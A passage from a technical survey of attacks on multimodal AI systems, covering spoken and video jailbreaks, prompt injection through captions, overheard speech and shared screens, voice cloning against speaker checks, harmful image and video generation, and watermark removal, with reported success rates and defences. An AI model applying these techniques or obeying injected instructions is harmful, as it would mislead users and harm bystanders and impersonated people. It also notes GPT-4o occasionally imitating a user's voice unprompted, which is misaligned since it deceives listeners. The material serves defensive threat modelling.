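| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% |

LLaMA-Omni was the only model on which speech was more effective than text. The success rates are rough because Song and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, 14% of the attacks on SALMONN worked, but a GPT-4o judge found policy violations in 58% of SALMONN's answers.

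The two measures also give conflicting results for distorted speech. Song and colleagues searched for changes to speed, pitch, volume and background noise that reduced refusals while keeping the words intelligible. On five models, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the share that the judge considered violations fell by 2 to 13 points. The distortion may have made the models misunderstand requests more often than it made them comply.

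Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested a jailbreak that wraps a forbidden request in a story, keeping the words the same and changing the delivery. On GPT-4o Realtime, it succeeded 44% of the time as text, 48% in a neutral synthetic voice and 54% in an authoritative one. The best of their five styles reached 58%. When they made the request without the story, an urgent voice raised success only from 1.0% to 1.6%. Tone therefore seems to strengthen a jailbreak that already works but achieves little alone.

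Their highest success rate, 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different attack that automatically refined each request over 30 rounds. The same process in a plain voice reached 89.61%, so vocal delivery added about nine points. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the typed story succeeded more often than any spoken version, mostly because the model's replies to speech broke off or became repetitive. In a small test with human speakers, an authoritative delivery produced two more successes out of 20 on each of two models, a difference too small to show much.

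*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that variations in human speech expose weaknesses, and it automates the search for effective styles. But much of the attack material still comes from text. Four of the eight attack methods in *JALMBench*, a benchmark covering 12 audio models, are text attacks converted to speech. A team can start by reading its existing jailbreak tests aloud, then add a smaller set that varies the voice. It should run them on its own product, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are older than the voice models that companies offer in 2026.

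### What a transcript removes and what it leaves

Converting speech to text before it reaches the model discards tone and emotion, as Yu and colleagues point out, so an authoritative voice has no more influence than a timid one. Non-speech sounds, such as a flushing toilet, are also lost unless the speech recogniser transcribes them. AudioHijack targets models that process sound directly, so an attacker facing a system that converts speech to text would have to fool the recogniser instead.

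A plain transcript still contains anything said aloud, including spoken instructions and jailbreak stories. It can even make an overheard instruction harder to detect, because it removes the evidence of who spoke. If a user says "read me my messages" and a voice on the television adds "and delete them", the transcript may join the two into one request. Speaker labels would help, but the software has to infer them and may get them wrong.

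On the native path, a safety check on a separate transcript would probably miss the instruction in a recording altered by AudioHijack, because it isn't among the spoken words. The team would also need to check the model's output and tool calls.

### A voice as proof of identity

Some services use a caller's voice to confirm who is calling. A speaker-verification system converts recordings of the customer into a list of numbers u, often called a voiceprint, and converts the new call into a similar list v. It then calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

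similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The system accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more customers who have a cold or a bad phone connection.

An attacker can exploit this calculation with a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech made to match a particular person and so brings v close to u. Testing a system on recordings of strangers therefore does little to show how well it rejects clones. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 but accepts a good clone 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker using the clone has an 83% chance of getting in within five tries. An attacker may also replay a genuine recording or compute a perturbation. Chen and colleagues cite two such attacks on speaker recognition, *Who is Real Bob?* (2021) and *PhoneyTalker* (2022).

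None of the audio experiments above included a speaker check, so they don't measure how often a cloned voice would pass one. Even a perfect check would be insufficient. In AudioHijack, a genuine user supplies the recording that contains the hostile instruction, so verifying the user's voice would give the attacker's instruction the user's privileges.

A model that processes audio natively receives clues to the speaker's identity and may respond as though it recognised them. This doesn't authenticate the speaker, because the model hasn't applied a tested threshold for a voice match. Designers should keep verification in separate software that decides which accounts and tools are available, and treat a matching voice as one piece of evidence. Banks and shops can ask for a second factor, such as approval in a phone app, before they move money or change an address. Stored voiceprints also need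 protection, because customers can't change their voices the way they can change a stolen password.

### Additional entries for a voice assistant

A text assistant's threat model should already cover prompt injection, jailbreaks and limits on tools. For a voice assistant, the team needs to add several things to the diagram:

- *People and loudspeakers within earshot.* Each is an outside party with an arrow to the microphone. Bystanders may also need protection, because the assistant can record people who never agreed to use it.
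- *Recordings that the user supplies.* The assistant should treat them as untrusted content, even when the user's live request arrives as sound too.
- *Each copy of the sound.* A speaker check needs its own arrow from the microphone, alongside those for the model and the transcript filter, and the diagram should show where software filters or compresses each copy.
- *Voiceprints and the decisions that depend on them.* The team should decide what a caller can do after a voice match alone, and plan for clones and replays.
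- *The route for confirmation.* A spoken "yes" could come from a bystander or a recording, so sensitive actions need a tap on a screen or another separate channel.

How much work each entry needs depends on the integration pattern. An interruption from the television is tolerable for a standalone language tutor that listens to pronunciation, but not for a kitchen speaker that can order groceries and unlock the front door, because the television audio could trigger either action.

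## Experiments with video inputs

A video is a series of pictures, usually with sound, so many attacks on images and audio apply to it in some form. However, the model normally receives only a sample of the frames.

### From a clip to tokens

An encoder turns each chosen frame into tokens, and a further step merges neighbouring tokens. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 14 by 14 grid reduced to 7 by 7, which cuts the number of tokens from 196 to 49.

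Developers merge tokens because the model has limited room. With N frames, P tokens per frame and L tokens of typed text, the input must satisfy

N × P + L ≤ B,

where B is the most tokens the model accepts. At 196 tokens each, 64 frames need 12,544 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 8,192 that Cao and colleagues cite for GPT-4. At 49 tokens each, they need 3,136. Newer models accept far more, but every extra token still costs computing time.

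Some systems also pass the soundtrack to the model, through an audio encoder or as a transcript, and others use a caption file supplied with the video. One upload may therefore need three arrows on the diagram, for the frames, the sound and the captions, and a check on the frames doesn't cover the other two.

### The gap between frames

A 10-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. If the software picks 64 of them, evenly spaced, about 9.4 seconds lie between one and the next. For a scene of s seconds at a random point in the clip, and a gap of g seconds that is longer than the scene,

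chance of missing the scene = 1 − s/g.

If software takes 64 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute clip, a four-second scene has a 57% chance of falling between them. In an hour-long clip, the frames are 56 seconds apart and the chance rises to 93%. Software that takes one frame every second would catch the scene in both clips, but it would have to process 600 frames for the first and 3,600 for the second. Cao and colleagues list open models that use each method. For example, Video-LLaVA takes 8 frames whatever the length of the clip, while LLaVA-Video takes one a second.

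Starting the sequence at a random moment stops an uploader from timing a scene to fall between two frames, and keeps the chance of missing a four-second scene at 57%. Picking all 64 frames at random also prevents this, but raises the chance of a miss to 65% because some frames fall close together. To catch every four-second scene, a safety check needs a frame at least every four seconds, or 150 frames for the 10-minute clip. A team can measure the gap between sampled frames in its own product by uploading a clip with a different number on every frame and asking the model which numbers appear.

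### Harmful scenes that go unreported

Cao and colleagues added violent, criminal or pornographic material to 200 ordinary videos. They replaced four seconds of each video with it, put it in a small clip in the corner of every frame (a fifth of the frame's height and width), or laid it half-transparent over the whole video. All three were plainly visible to a person. They asked five open models directly whether the video contained that kind of material. The table gives the share of videos for which the models answered no, averaged over the five.

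| Method | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second replacement | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Clip in the corner | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Gaps between sampled frames can't explain most of these failures. The overlay was in every frame. In the paper's example, 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video are eight seconds apart, so a four-second replacement would include a sampled frame about half the time. Yet the models did not report over 90% of the replacements.

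Some information seems to be lost inside the model. Cao and colleagues identified harmful videos more reliably from the output of LLaVA-Video's image encoder than the complete model did. Merging tokens also appears to contribute to the loss when clips are small. LLaVA-Video missed at least 20% of corner clips until they filled a quarter of the picture.

A correct "yes" was also of limited use. In nine examples, the researchers then asked when the material appeared, and every answer was wrong, so a human moderator who jumped to the reported time would not find it. One answer placed a four-second scene at 102 minutes in a video that lasted less than three minutes.

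These results are for open models, mostly from 2024, and don't show how often current commercial products fail. The experiments also asked the models a direct question, whereas Cao and colleagues worry about a user who reads a summary and assumes that the video is harmless. A summary might leave out even more, because nobody has asked the model to look for anything.

### Jailbreaks that use a video

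*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,132 ten-second synthetic videos, each paired with two typed requests. One request states the harmful aim openly, and the other replaces the harmful words with a phrase such as "the device shown in the video".

Across 24 models, the open requests succeeded 39% of the time and the reworded ones 67%. Commercial models were less vulnerable than most open ones, but rewording still raised the success rate from 15% to 43% on GPT-4o and from 8% to 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages combine risks of very different severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 75% of the reworded requests for specialised advice, which Liu and colleagues describe as generally low-risk, but only 1% of those about violent crime.

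Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) added the comparison with text alone in *V-DEAL*. They ran the same requests with and without the video on six open models, using 5,020 videos from three collections, including the one from Liu and colleagues. The table shows the average success rates.

| Typed request | No video | Harmful video |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 14% | 36% |
| Harmless wording that refers to the video | 12% | 48% |

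Adding a video to an openly harmful request more than doubled its success rate, although it slightly reduced success on one of the six models. The 12% baseline is weak because a question about a missing video gives the model little to answer.

The models hadn't simply misread the videos, because they labelled the content correctly between 81% and 96% of the time. To look for another cause, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a model's internal state resembled its state when refusing. If r is the average state for refusals, o the average for other answers and h the state to be tested, then

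refusal score = h · (r − o) / |r − o|.

On all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question scored lower than an openly harmful request typed without a video. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, for instance, the scores were 10.8 and 42.0. This fits the explanation that safety training has taught the models to refuse mainly based on a request's wording, though the scores alone can't prove it.

Prompting the models to describe the harmful evidence in a video before deciding whether to answer cut the attack success rate from 48% to 0.8%. With this prompt, some models refused more than 90% of the requests. The test used only harmful videos, so a team would need to measure how many ordinary videos the prompt also blocks.

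### Video compared with still images

A team can reuse its image tests if a still picture works as well as a clip. Liu and colleagues varied the number of frames and found that one frame achieved most of the effect. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the reworded requests succeeded 67% of the time with one frame and 77% with 64. The change was larger on LLaVA-Video-72B, where the success rate of openly harmful requests rose from 52% to 72%.

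Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, compared formats more closely. They joined four two-second scenes related to a harmful request into a video and wrote the request at the bottom of the frame. They also sent the same frames as separate images, a motionless video of the written request, and a video of one scene repeated four times.

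| Model | Frames sent as images | Motionless video of the text | One scene repeated | Four different scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 73% | 55% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47% | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33% | 40% | 28% | 51% |

Attacks using the same frames succeeded 15 to 30 percentage points more often as a video than as images, so image tests can underestimate the risk. Kang and colleagues also conclude that moving videos are more dangerous than motionless ones, but on two of the four models the difference was less than half a percentage point. For those models, the video format and the written words seem to matter more than movement.

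The attack succeeded less often on two commercial models. With five scenes and the request written in the video, it succeeded 41% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23% on GPT-5-mini. Going from one scene to five raised the rate by seven points on Gemini and lowered it by three on GPT-5-mini. The typed prompt also placed the task in a story designed to encourage compliance, and the comparison has no text-only condition, so these rates can't be attributed to the video alone.

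Kang and colleagues defended against the attack by sending one random frame to the same model as an image and blocking the video if the model refused. This cut the attack's average success rate on the four open models from 67% to 17%. However, the written request appeared at the bottom of every frame, so the check could use any of them. An attacker who showed the words for only four seconds of a 10-minute clip would escape a one-frame check more than 99% of the time.

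### Subtitles and transcripts

*TempJail* (2026) spreads a jailbreak across timed subtitles, with several lines of dialogue before the harmful request. Its preliminary experiments used five-second videos at 10 frames a second, and the models received all 50 frames. A product that samples one frame a second would receive about five and might miss much of the dialogue, so the method needs testing at the product's own sampling rate. *SceneJail* (2026) uses a harmful request that draws on the scene in the video, and it outperformed five earlier attacks on all eight models tested.

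An uploader can also put indirect prompt injections in a video's subtitles to target someone who asks for a summary. On-screen text worked in the surgical-video test, but a caption file is an easier route. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) mentions attacks through modified YouTube transcripts as an example but gives no success rate.

A caption file is ordinary text, so findings on text injection apply to it, including those on invisible characters. The attacker doesn't have to alter the picture or the sound, and a viewer who leaves captions off won't see the instruction. A summarising tool that reads only the transcript may not open the video. The caption file should therefore appear on the diagram as a separate source that the uploader controls.

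A system can compare the captions with its own transcript of the speech and flag long passages that nobody says. This fails if the attacker has someone speak the instruction, and it will raise false alarms on translated subtitles. Deleting suspicious words from the picture is even harder. One of the comparison defences in *ARGUS* (2025) uses a video-editing model to remove injected text but keep genuine subtitles, so the model must distinguish two kinds of text that may look identical.

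### Live cameras and shared screens

The jailbreak and omission experiments used complete video files. A live feed has no known length, so the software can't spread a fixed number of frames across it and has to pick frames as they arrive. An attacker who doesn't know when frames are picked must keep an instruction in view for longer than the gap between them, for example on a poster or a T-shirt. Distance, angle and motion blur also make small writing harder to read.

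An attacker avoids those difficulties when the user shares a screen. An incoming message, a banner advertisement or a web page in another window can show the model sharp text for several seconds, and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer. The same frames may contain passwords, customer records or a colleague's messages that the user didn't mean to share. Sharing one window instead of the whole screen reduces both risks, because the model sees less private data and fewer places where an attacker could put text.

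Delay can also cause an agent to click the wrong thing. If a model chooses a button from a frame taken two seconds ago, a pop-up may have covered that button by the time the click arrives. The software can take a new frame just before a sensitive action and stop if the relevant part of the screen has changed.

### Attacks that run up costs

One way an attacker can waste a provider's computing time is to submit a long video. At one frame a second and 49 tokens a frame, a 10-minute clip produces 29,400 tokens and a two-hour clip produces 352,800. An ordinary attention layer relates every token to every other, so it has 144 times as many pairs to process for the two-hour clip. If the system instead samples a fixed 64 frames from each clip, both produce 3,136 tokens.

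Sampling frames at a fixed rate avoids missing scenes, but long uploads then require a lot of computation. Sampling a fixed number of frames limits the computation but misses more scenes. A file-size limit gives little protection, because two hours of a motionless picture compress into a small file. Designers can instead limit the duration and the number of frames, and count both against the user's quota. An agent that reprocesses the clip at every step multiplies the computation, so the quota should cover the whole task.

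The other way is to force a long output. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed a patch that makes a model keep writing when it is placed in a corner of every frame. The same patch worked on new videos without further computation. On driving videos, it raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average response from 28 tokens to 334 and its response time from 1.1 seconds to 9.4. An older attack designed for single images, which they adapted to video, produced only 31 tokens.

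The headline result for the video attack is a more than 205-fold increase in output tokens. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports about an eightfold increase for the older attack on still images. The video figure is larger partly because Qwen3-VL normally answered the driving questions in two tokens, so reaching the test's limit of 512 would be a 256-fold increase. If a product only needs a "yes" or "no", capping the answer at a few tokens would stop most of this attack. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, so systems built on open models are more exposed.

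### What carries over from images

Evidence on video is more limited than on images and audio, where researchers have attacked commercial products and made agents misuse tools. The video experiments described here mostly used open models and clips of a few seconds to a few minutes, and none measured whether an instruction in a video could make an agent use a tool. Some findings about images can also apply to video, because each frame selected from a video passes through an image encoder.

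| Finding for images | Use it for video? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readable words can redirect a model | Yes | The surgical test confirms it, provided the words are on a chosen frame and survive token merging |
| Resizing can reveal hidden words | Yes, but test it | Software shrinks frames too, though video compression may destroy the fine detail |
| A sequence of pictures can stand for a command | Yes, for agents | A video is already a sequence, but the relevant pictures must all be among the chosen frames |
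| Computed changes can cause a wrong description | Uncertain | The changes must survive video compression and the merging of information across frames |
| Computed jailbreaks transfer poorly to closed models | Yes, as a reason for low priority | Video adds obstacles, and readable words are easier to use |

The audio findings also apply to a video's soundtrack, but how far depends on whether the model receives the sound itself or only a transcript.

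## Experiments with generated text, images, speech and video

A generated output can harm the user who relies on it, the operator whose system receives it, a person it depicts or imitates, or other software that processes it. Much of the harm from text and code occurs through other software, while pictures, speech and video more often harm people who have never used the product. A data flow diagram that ends at the user's screen omits those victims.

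The victim also affects who can repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of generative AI threats that security failures more often lead to technical countermeasures, while safety harms depend more on platform policy, legislation and coordination between institutions. A website's operator can fix a flaw that lets a model's reply run as code, but someone whose face appears in a fabricated picture needs other companies to remove the copies.

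*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. The experts expected attacks to outpace existing defences at first. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing a fingerprint of each upload with a shared list, which works because the same material often recirculates. This method misses newly generated pictures because they aren't on the list. In 2023, a US clearing house received a million reports in a day for the first time because of one viral meme, and it could manage them only because software grouped the copies. A million different generated pictures would be much harder to group.

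### Text and code that other software acts on

Whether a model's reply runs as code depends on the software that receives it. For example, a shop might use a model to summarise customer reviews and insert the summary into a page on its staff website. If a hostile review leads the model to include a script, the browser may run it with the access of the employee who opened the page. A plain text window would only display the script. A filter for insults or dangerous advice would probably pass the summary in both cases.

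| What receives the output | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The reader's browser runs a script | Convert special characters so that the browser displays them as text |
| Chat window that formats replies | It fetches an image from an address containing private data | Load images only from approved sites |
| Database | A command changes or deletes records | Let the model supply only the values in a fixed query, and use a read-only account |
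| Spreadsheet | A cell that begins with an equals sign runs as a formula | Store the cell as text |
| Code runner | A program deletes files or contacts other computers | Run it in isolation, without passwords or network access |
| Package installer | It downloads a malicious library that the model named | Allow only approved libraries |

Researchers have extracted data from deployed assistants through images that the chat window fetched. Other failures in the table can happen without an attacker. A model can write a faulty deletion command or invent the name of a library, although an attacker could then publish malicious code under that name.

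Image output can also belong in this table, because an SVG file describes a picture in text and may contain a script. A service that generates SVG files should convert them to pixels or remove any scripts before displaying them.

These controls are less useful for code that a developer copies into another product, because a flaw may be harmless in an isolated test and only matter once the program handles real customers. Such code needs the same review and testing as code from an unknown contractor.

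### Harmless objects that make a harmful picture

An image generator usually runs inside a larger service. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical steps: a text filter checks the request, a rewriting step may add detail, the model generates the picture, and an image checker inspects it. Rewriting can add words the user never typed, as in the example of the misspelt name tag on Homer Simpson, so the service should also check the rewritten request.

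All of these checks can miss a picture whose parts are harmless separately but not together, such as a syringe and white powder, which can suggest drug use. Zhang and colleagues collected 51 such pairs and tested ten models that accept only text and three that also accept pictures. The attacker in these tests writes ordinary sentences, without disguised words or access to the model.

An attack succeeded only if both objects appeared and an automated judge found the combination unsafe, so

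success rate = share of pictures with both objects × share of those that are unsafe.

| Model | Both objects appear | Unsafe when both appear | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 85% | 41% |
| SDXL | 77% | 93% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 97% | 91% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-image-2 | 88% | 96% | 84% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems safer mainly because it often leaves out one of the objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions. But the figure for FLUX.1 is partly circular, because they screened the prompts with FLUX.1 and discarded those that didn't produce the intended picture. They didn't screen the prompts with GPT-image-2, and the attack still succeeded against it 84% of the time.

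The pictures vary widely in severity. One pair, a child and an arcade, counts as underage gambling, but blocking it would also block ordinary pictures of a birthday outing. The success rates for the categories a team cares about are therefore more useful than the average.

Attackers can also supply pictures for a model to merge or edit. GPT-image-2 produced an unsafe result in 67% of attempts to merge two harmless pictures and 30% of attempts to add an object to an existing one. The rate for editing was lower mostly because many edits failed, with both objects appearing only 41% of the time. Editing also makes it easy to target a real person, as when users of xAI's Grok sexualised people's photos. Prompt filters and image checkers cannot detect whether the person in a photo agreed to the edit.

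Zhang and colleagues then ran existing filters on unsafe pictures from FLUX.1 and on safe ones. They emphasise the share of unsafe pictures each filter caught, but their precision figures also let readers calculate the share of safe pictures it wrongly flagged.

| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe pictures caught | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
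| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 47% | 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 53% | 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92% | 35% |

The combined filter would make a real product almost unusable, despite its good results in the other columns, because most requests are harmless and it blocks a third of those (last column). NSFW-T also needs the prompt, so it can't help a social network that receives only the finished picture.

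### Imitated voices

A cloned voice harms the person it deceives and often the person it imitates, even if neither uses the service that generated it. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

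Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone 220 people's voices and asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked the same question about 100 public figures, using different cloning software. The table gives the share of "same person" answers (the median listener's share for Barrington and colleagues, the average of all answers for Tang and Groh).

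| Recordings | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

The lower figures in the last column don't necessarily mean that the clones were worse. Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners often failed to match even two genuine recordings. The match rate for clones was only ten percentage points lower. Most answers came from listeners who hadn't identified the speaker, so neither study shows how well a parent would recognise an imitation of their child. A frightened parent on the phone also has no second recording for comparison.

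Asking people to listen for artificial voices doesn't help much. In another test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised 61% of clones as AI-generated but also mistook 33% of real voices for AI. At those rates, if one call in 100 used a clone, only about 2% of the calls people suspected would be fake. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance on 16 excerpts from scam calls, partly because they relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, which current software can reproduce. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) is slightly more reassuring, since it didn't find that people judged clones more human than real voices, as has been reported for AI-generated faces.

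Speaker-verification software isn't dependable against cloned voices. The review by Zhang and colleagues cites error rates of up to 23% on high-quality synthetic speech. That figure is a maximum from another report, so a bank can't use it to predict how often a clone would pass its own voice log-in. Calling back on a known number protects a bank or a parent better than listening carefully to the voice.

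A conversational assistant does not need to copy voices, so its developer can restrict it to a few approved ones. In 2024, OpenAI listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks it evaluated for GPT-4o. It trained the model to answer in the voice sample supplied in the system prompt, allowed only preselected voices, and added a classifier to detect other voices. The restriction was necessary because the model could imitate a voice it had just heard. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* quotes OpenAI's admission that in rare cases GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

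These details describe GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI now uses GPT-Live-1 for paying customers and GPT-Live-1 mini for free accounts. Both produce live speech, so a voice check has to stop an imitation partway through a sentence. A team that builds on a newer model should run its own tests of this, with long conversations and several speakers.

A service that sells voice cloning can't use a short list of approved voices, but it could ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence before it creates a clone. This stops someone who has only an old recording, but not someone who can generate the sentence with another company's cloning software.

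### Tests of video generators

Frames that look innocent separately can form a harmful video. The attack in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) splits a forbidden request into several scenes. In *The Price of Consistency* (2026), the attacker supplies a picture that carries the harmful context, so the typed request can be milder. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful video.

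| Video generator | Split scenes, 2025 | Picture and text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 69% | 62% |
| Hailuo (version 2.3 in 2026) | 84% | 75% |
| Kling 1.0 | 79% | – |
| Veo 2 | 78% | – |
| Luma Ray2 | 77% | – |
| Grok Imagine | – | 78% |

The two columns don't show that generators became safer, because the attacks and some of the versions differ. Unmodified requests from a standard set of harmful prompts already worked 33% of the time on Veo 2 and 41% on Hailuo. Splitting and rewording the scenes raised these rates only to 43% and 56%, so the rest of the headline figures presumably comes from other steps in the attack.

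*Between Safe Boundaries* (2026), which tests newer systems including Veo 3.1, counts an attack as successful only if the request passes the safety filter and the video contains harmful material. Counting every request that passes the filter as a success would overstate the danger. In *The Price of Consistency*, giving the attack more candidates to choose from got more requests through the filter but didn't steadily increase the share of harmful videos.

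Outsiders can't easily tell which check stopped a request. *SPARK* (2025) made 50 attack attempts on each commercial service and inferred from the responses whether it filtered prompts, finished videos or both. A customer who builds on such a service should ask the provider which checks it uses, because a prompt filter won't detect a harmful picture that a user uploads. The customer should also ask how many frames the output check examines, since a harmful action may occur between those frames.

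### Filtering before, during and after generation

| Output | Before generation | During generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Cheap, but attackers can reword requests | Can stop a long reply early | Strongest for code, because the receiving software can limit what it does |
| Images | Misses uploaded pictures and flags many harmless requests | Can suppress a known subject, but also affects others | Examines the actual picture, but often misses its meaning |
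| Speech | Can check the script and the right to use a voice | Essential in live conversation | Works for recordings, but too late for a live call |
| Video | Cheap, but misses meaning spread over several scenes | Reduces harm but can change harmless videos | Can examine action and sound, at a high computing cost |

A filter that runs before generation avoids the computation needed to produce a forbidden picture or video, while one that runs afterwards can check the result as well as the request. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve two image checkers by training them on harmful combinations. The share of unsafe pictures caught by one of them, MultiHeaded, rose from 21% to 91% when the test used the same pairs of objects as the training, but only to 68% when the pairs were new. Because attackers can keep inventing pairs, 68% is the better estimate of how well the checker would perform against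 them.

Controls inside an image model also have side effects. Concept erasure alters a model to stop it generating a chosen subject. The strongest of nine methods reduced the success rate of attacks on SDXL from 77% to 55%, but the share of unrelated pairs that the model generated correctly also fell, from 89% to 71%. For example, erasing syringes to prevent pictures of drug use would also spoil illustrations for a vaccination leaflet.

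Video defences also let many harmful requests through. *SafeCA* (2026) reports that 45% still succeeded with keyword detection, 43% with VideoEraser and 40% with SAFREE. VideoEraser and SAFREE both intervene during generation. With the SafeCA method, which adjusts how the model connects words to parts of the picture, 24% succeeded. VideoEraser and SAFREE also changed harmless videos substantially, although the general content remained similar. On a scale where 1 means an identical picture structure, their versions scored 0.11 and 0.19 against the originals.

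All of these controls depend on the attacker using a supervised service. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that the refusal rules, terms of service and logs of a cloud service don't apply to an open model running on the attacker's computer. The attacker can also remove much of the model's safety training. The operator of a closed service should still filter its outputs, but a bank or newspaper has to plan for fakes from generators without filters.

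### What labels and watermarks prove

Once a picture has left the service, a provenance label or a watermark may still identify its origin. A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file that states, for example, which program created the file and how it was edited. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key made the statement and that the signed content hasn't changed since, but not that the statement is true. A screenshot is usually a new file without the label, so a missing label doesn't prove anything about the picture's origin.

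A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself and can survive a screenshot. Many image watermarks encode a string of bits. A detector reads the bits from the picture and compares them with the expected string. In a picture without the watermark, each bit matches by chance half the time. If the string has 32 bits and the detector requires at least 28 matches, then

chance of a false alarm = [C(32,28) + C(32,29) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² ≈ 1 in 100,000,

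where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k matching bits from 32. A match is therefore good evidence for one picture, but a platform that scanned 100 million real photos would still flag about 1,000 of them.

Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) distinguishes watermark removal, where an attacker makes the detector miss a generated picture, from forgery, where the attacker makes it flag a picture that the generator didn't produce. Forgery could help someone dismiss a genuine photo of their misconduct as AI-generated. Both attacks are much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without the watermark. A user can get close to such a pair by uploading a photo and asking for a tiny edit.

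### Removing watermarks in practice

Cao, Li and colleagues (*MarkNull*, 2026) assumed an attacker who doesn't know how the watermark works and can't use its detector. Their method encodes the picture with a public image model, adjusts the encoding to weaken any link with the random noise the picture was generated from, and decodes it again. They tested nine watermarks on 100 pictures each. For the eight watermarks that encode a string, the table gives the average share of bits that a detector still read correctly.

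| Treatment | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 93.9% |
| UnMarker, an earlier removal method | 91.8% |
| CtrlRegen+, an earlier removal method | 65.1% |
| MarkNull | 53.1% |

Guessing the bits would give 50% accuracy. The average makes MarkNull look slightly more effective than it is, because accuracy is above 50% for some watermarks and near 42% for others. A detector could reverse the bits when accuracy is below 50%, turning 42% into 58%. Counted this way, the average is about 57%, which is still too low to pass most practical thresholds. A faster version of the attack takes half a second per picture.

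Cao and colleagues also attacked SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, using the Gemini assistant as the detector. Eight of nine methods removed the watermark from all 20 pictures. The ninth, a simple method, never succeeded, which suggests that Gemini was detecting the watermark rather than guessing. With only 20 pictures, the true success rate of the other eight could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). On two video watermarks, MarkNull reduced the share of bits read correctly to 47% and 50%, but the clips had only 16 small frames.

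Removing a watermark may not require a specialised method. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, found that adding a second watermark to marked pictures reliably suppressed the first in tests of 96 combinations of pictures and watermarks. This could happen by accident if someone generates a picture with one company's tool and edits it with another's.

### Whether a strong watermark is possible

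In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality. They prove that no watermark is strong if the attacker can judge whether a new version is as good as the old one, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality and eventually lead to very different good answers.

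Only a small share of the good answers to a request can carry the watermark, or the detector would often flag work that didn't come from the model. An attacker who knows nothing about the watermark can start with a watermarked answer and make small changes, keeping each one only if the quality hasn't fallen. After enough changes the answer no longer depends on the starting point, a property called mixing. It is then roughly a random good answer, so it probably doesn't carry the watermark.

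In tests on three text watermarks, altering the watermarked texts lowered the average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, accept the proof but dispute that its assumptions hold in practice. Even after hundreds of changes to a text, language models correctly identified which of two originals it came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and about 10% of the time after human reviewers rejected texts whose quality had dropped.

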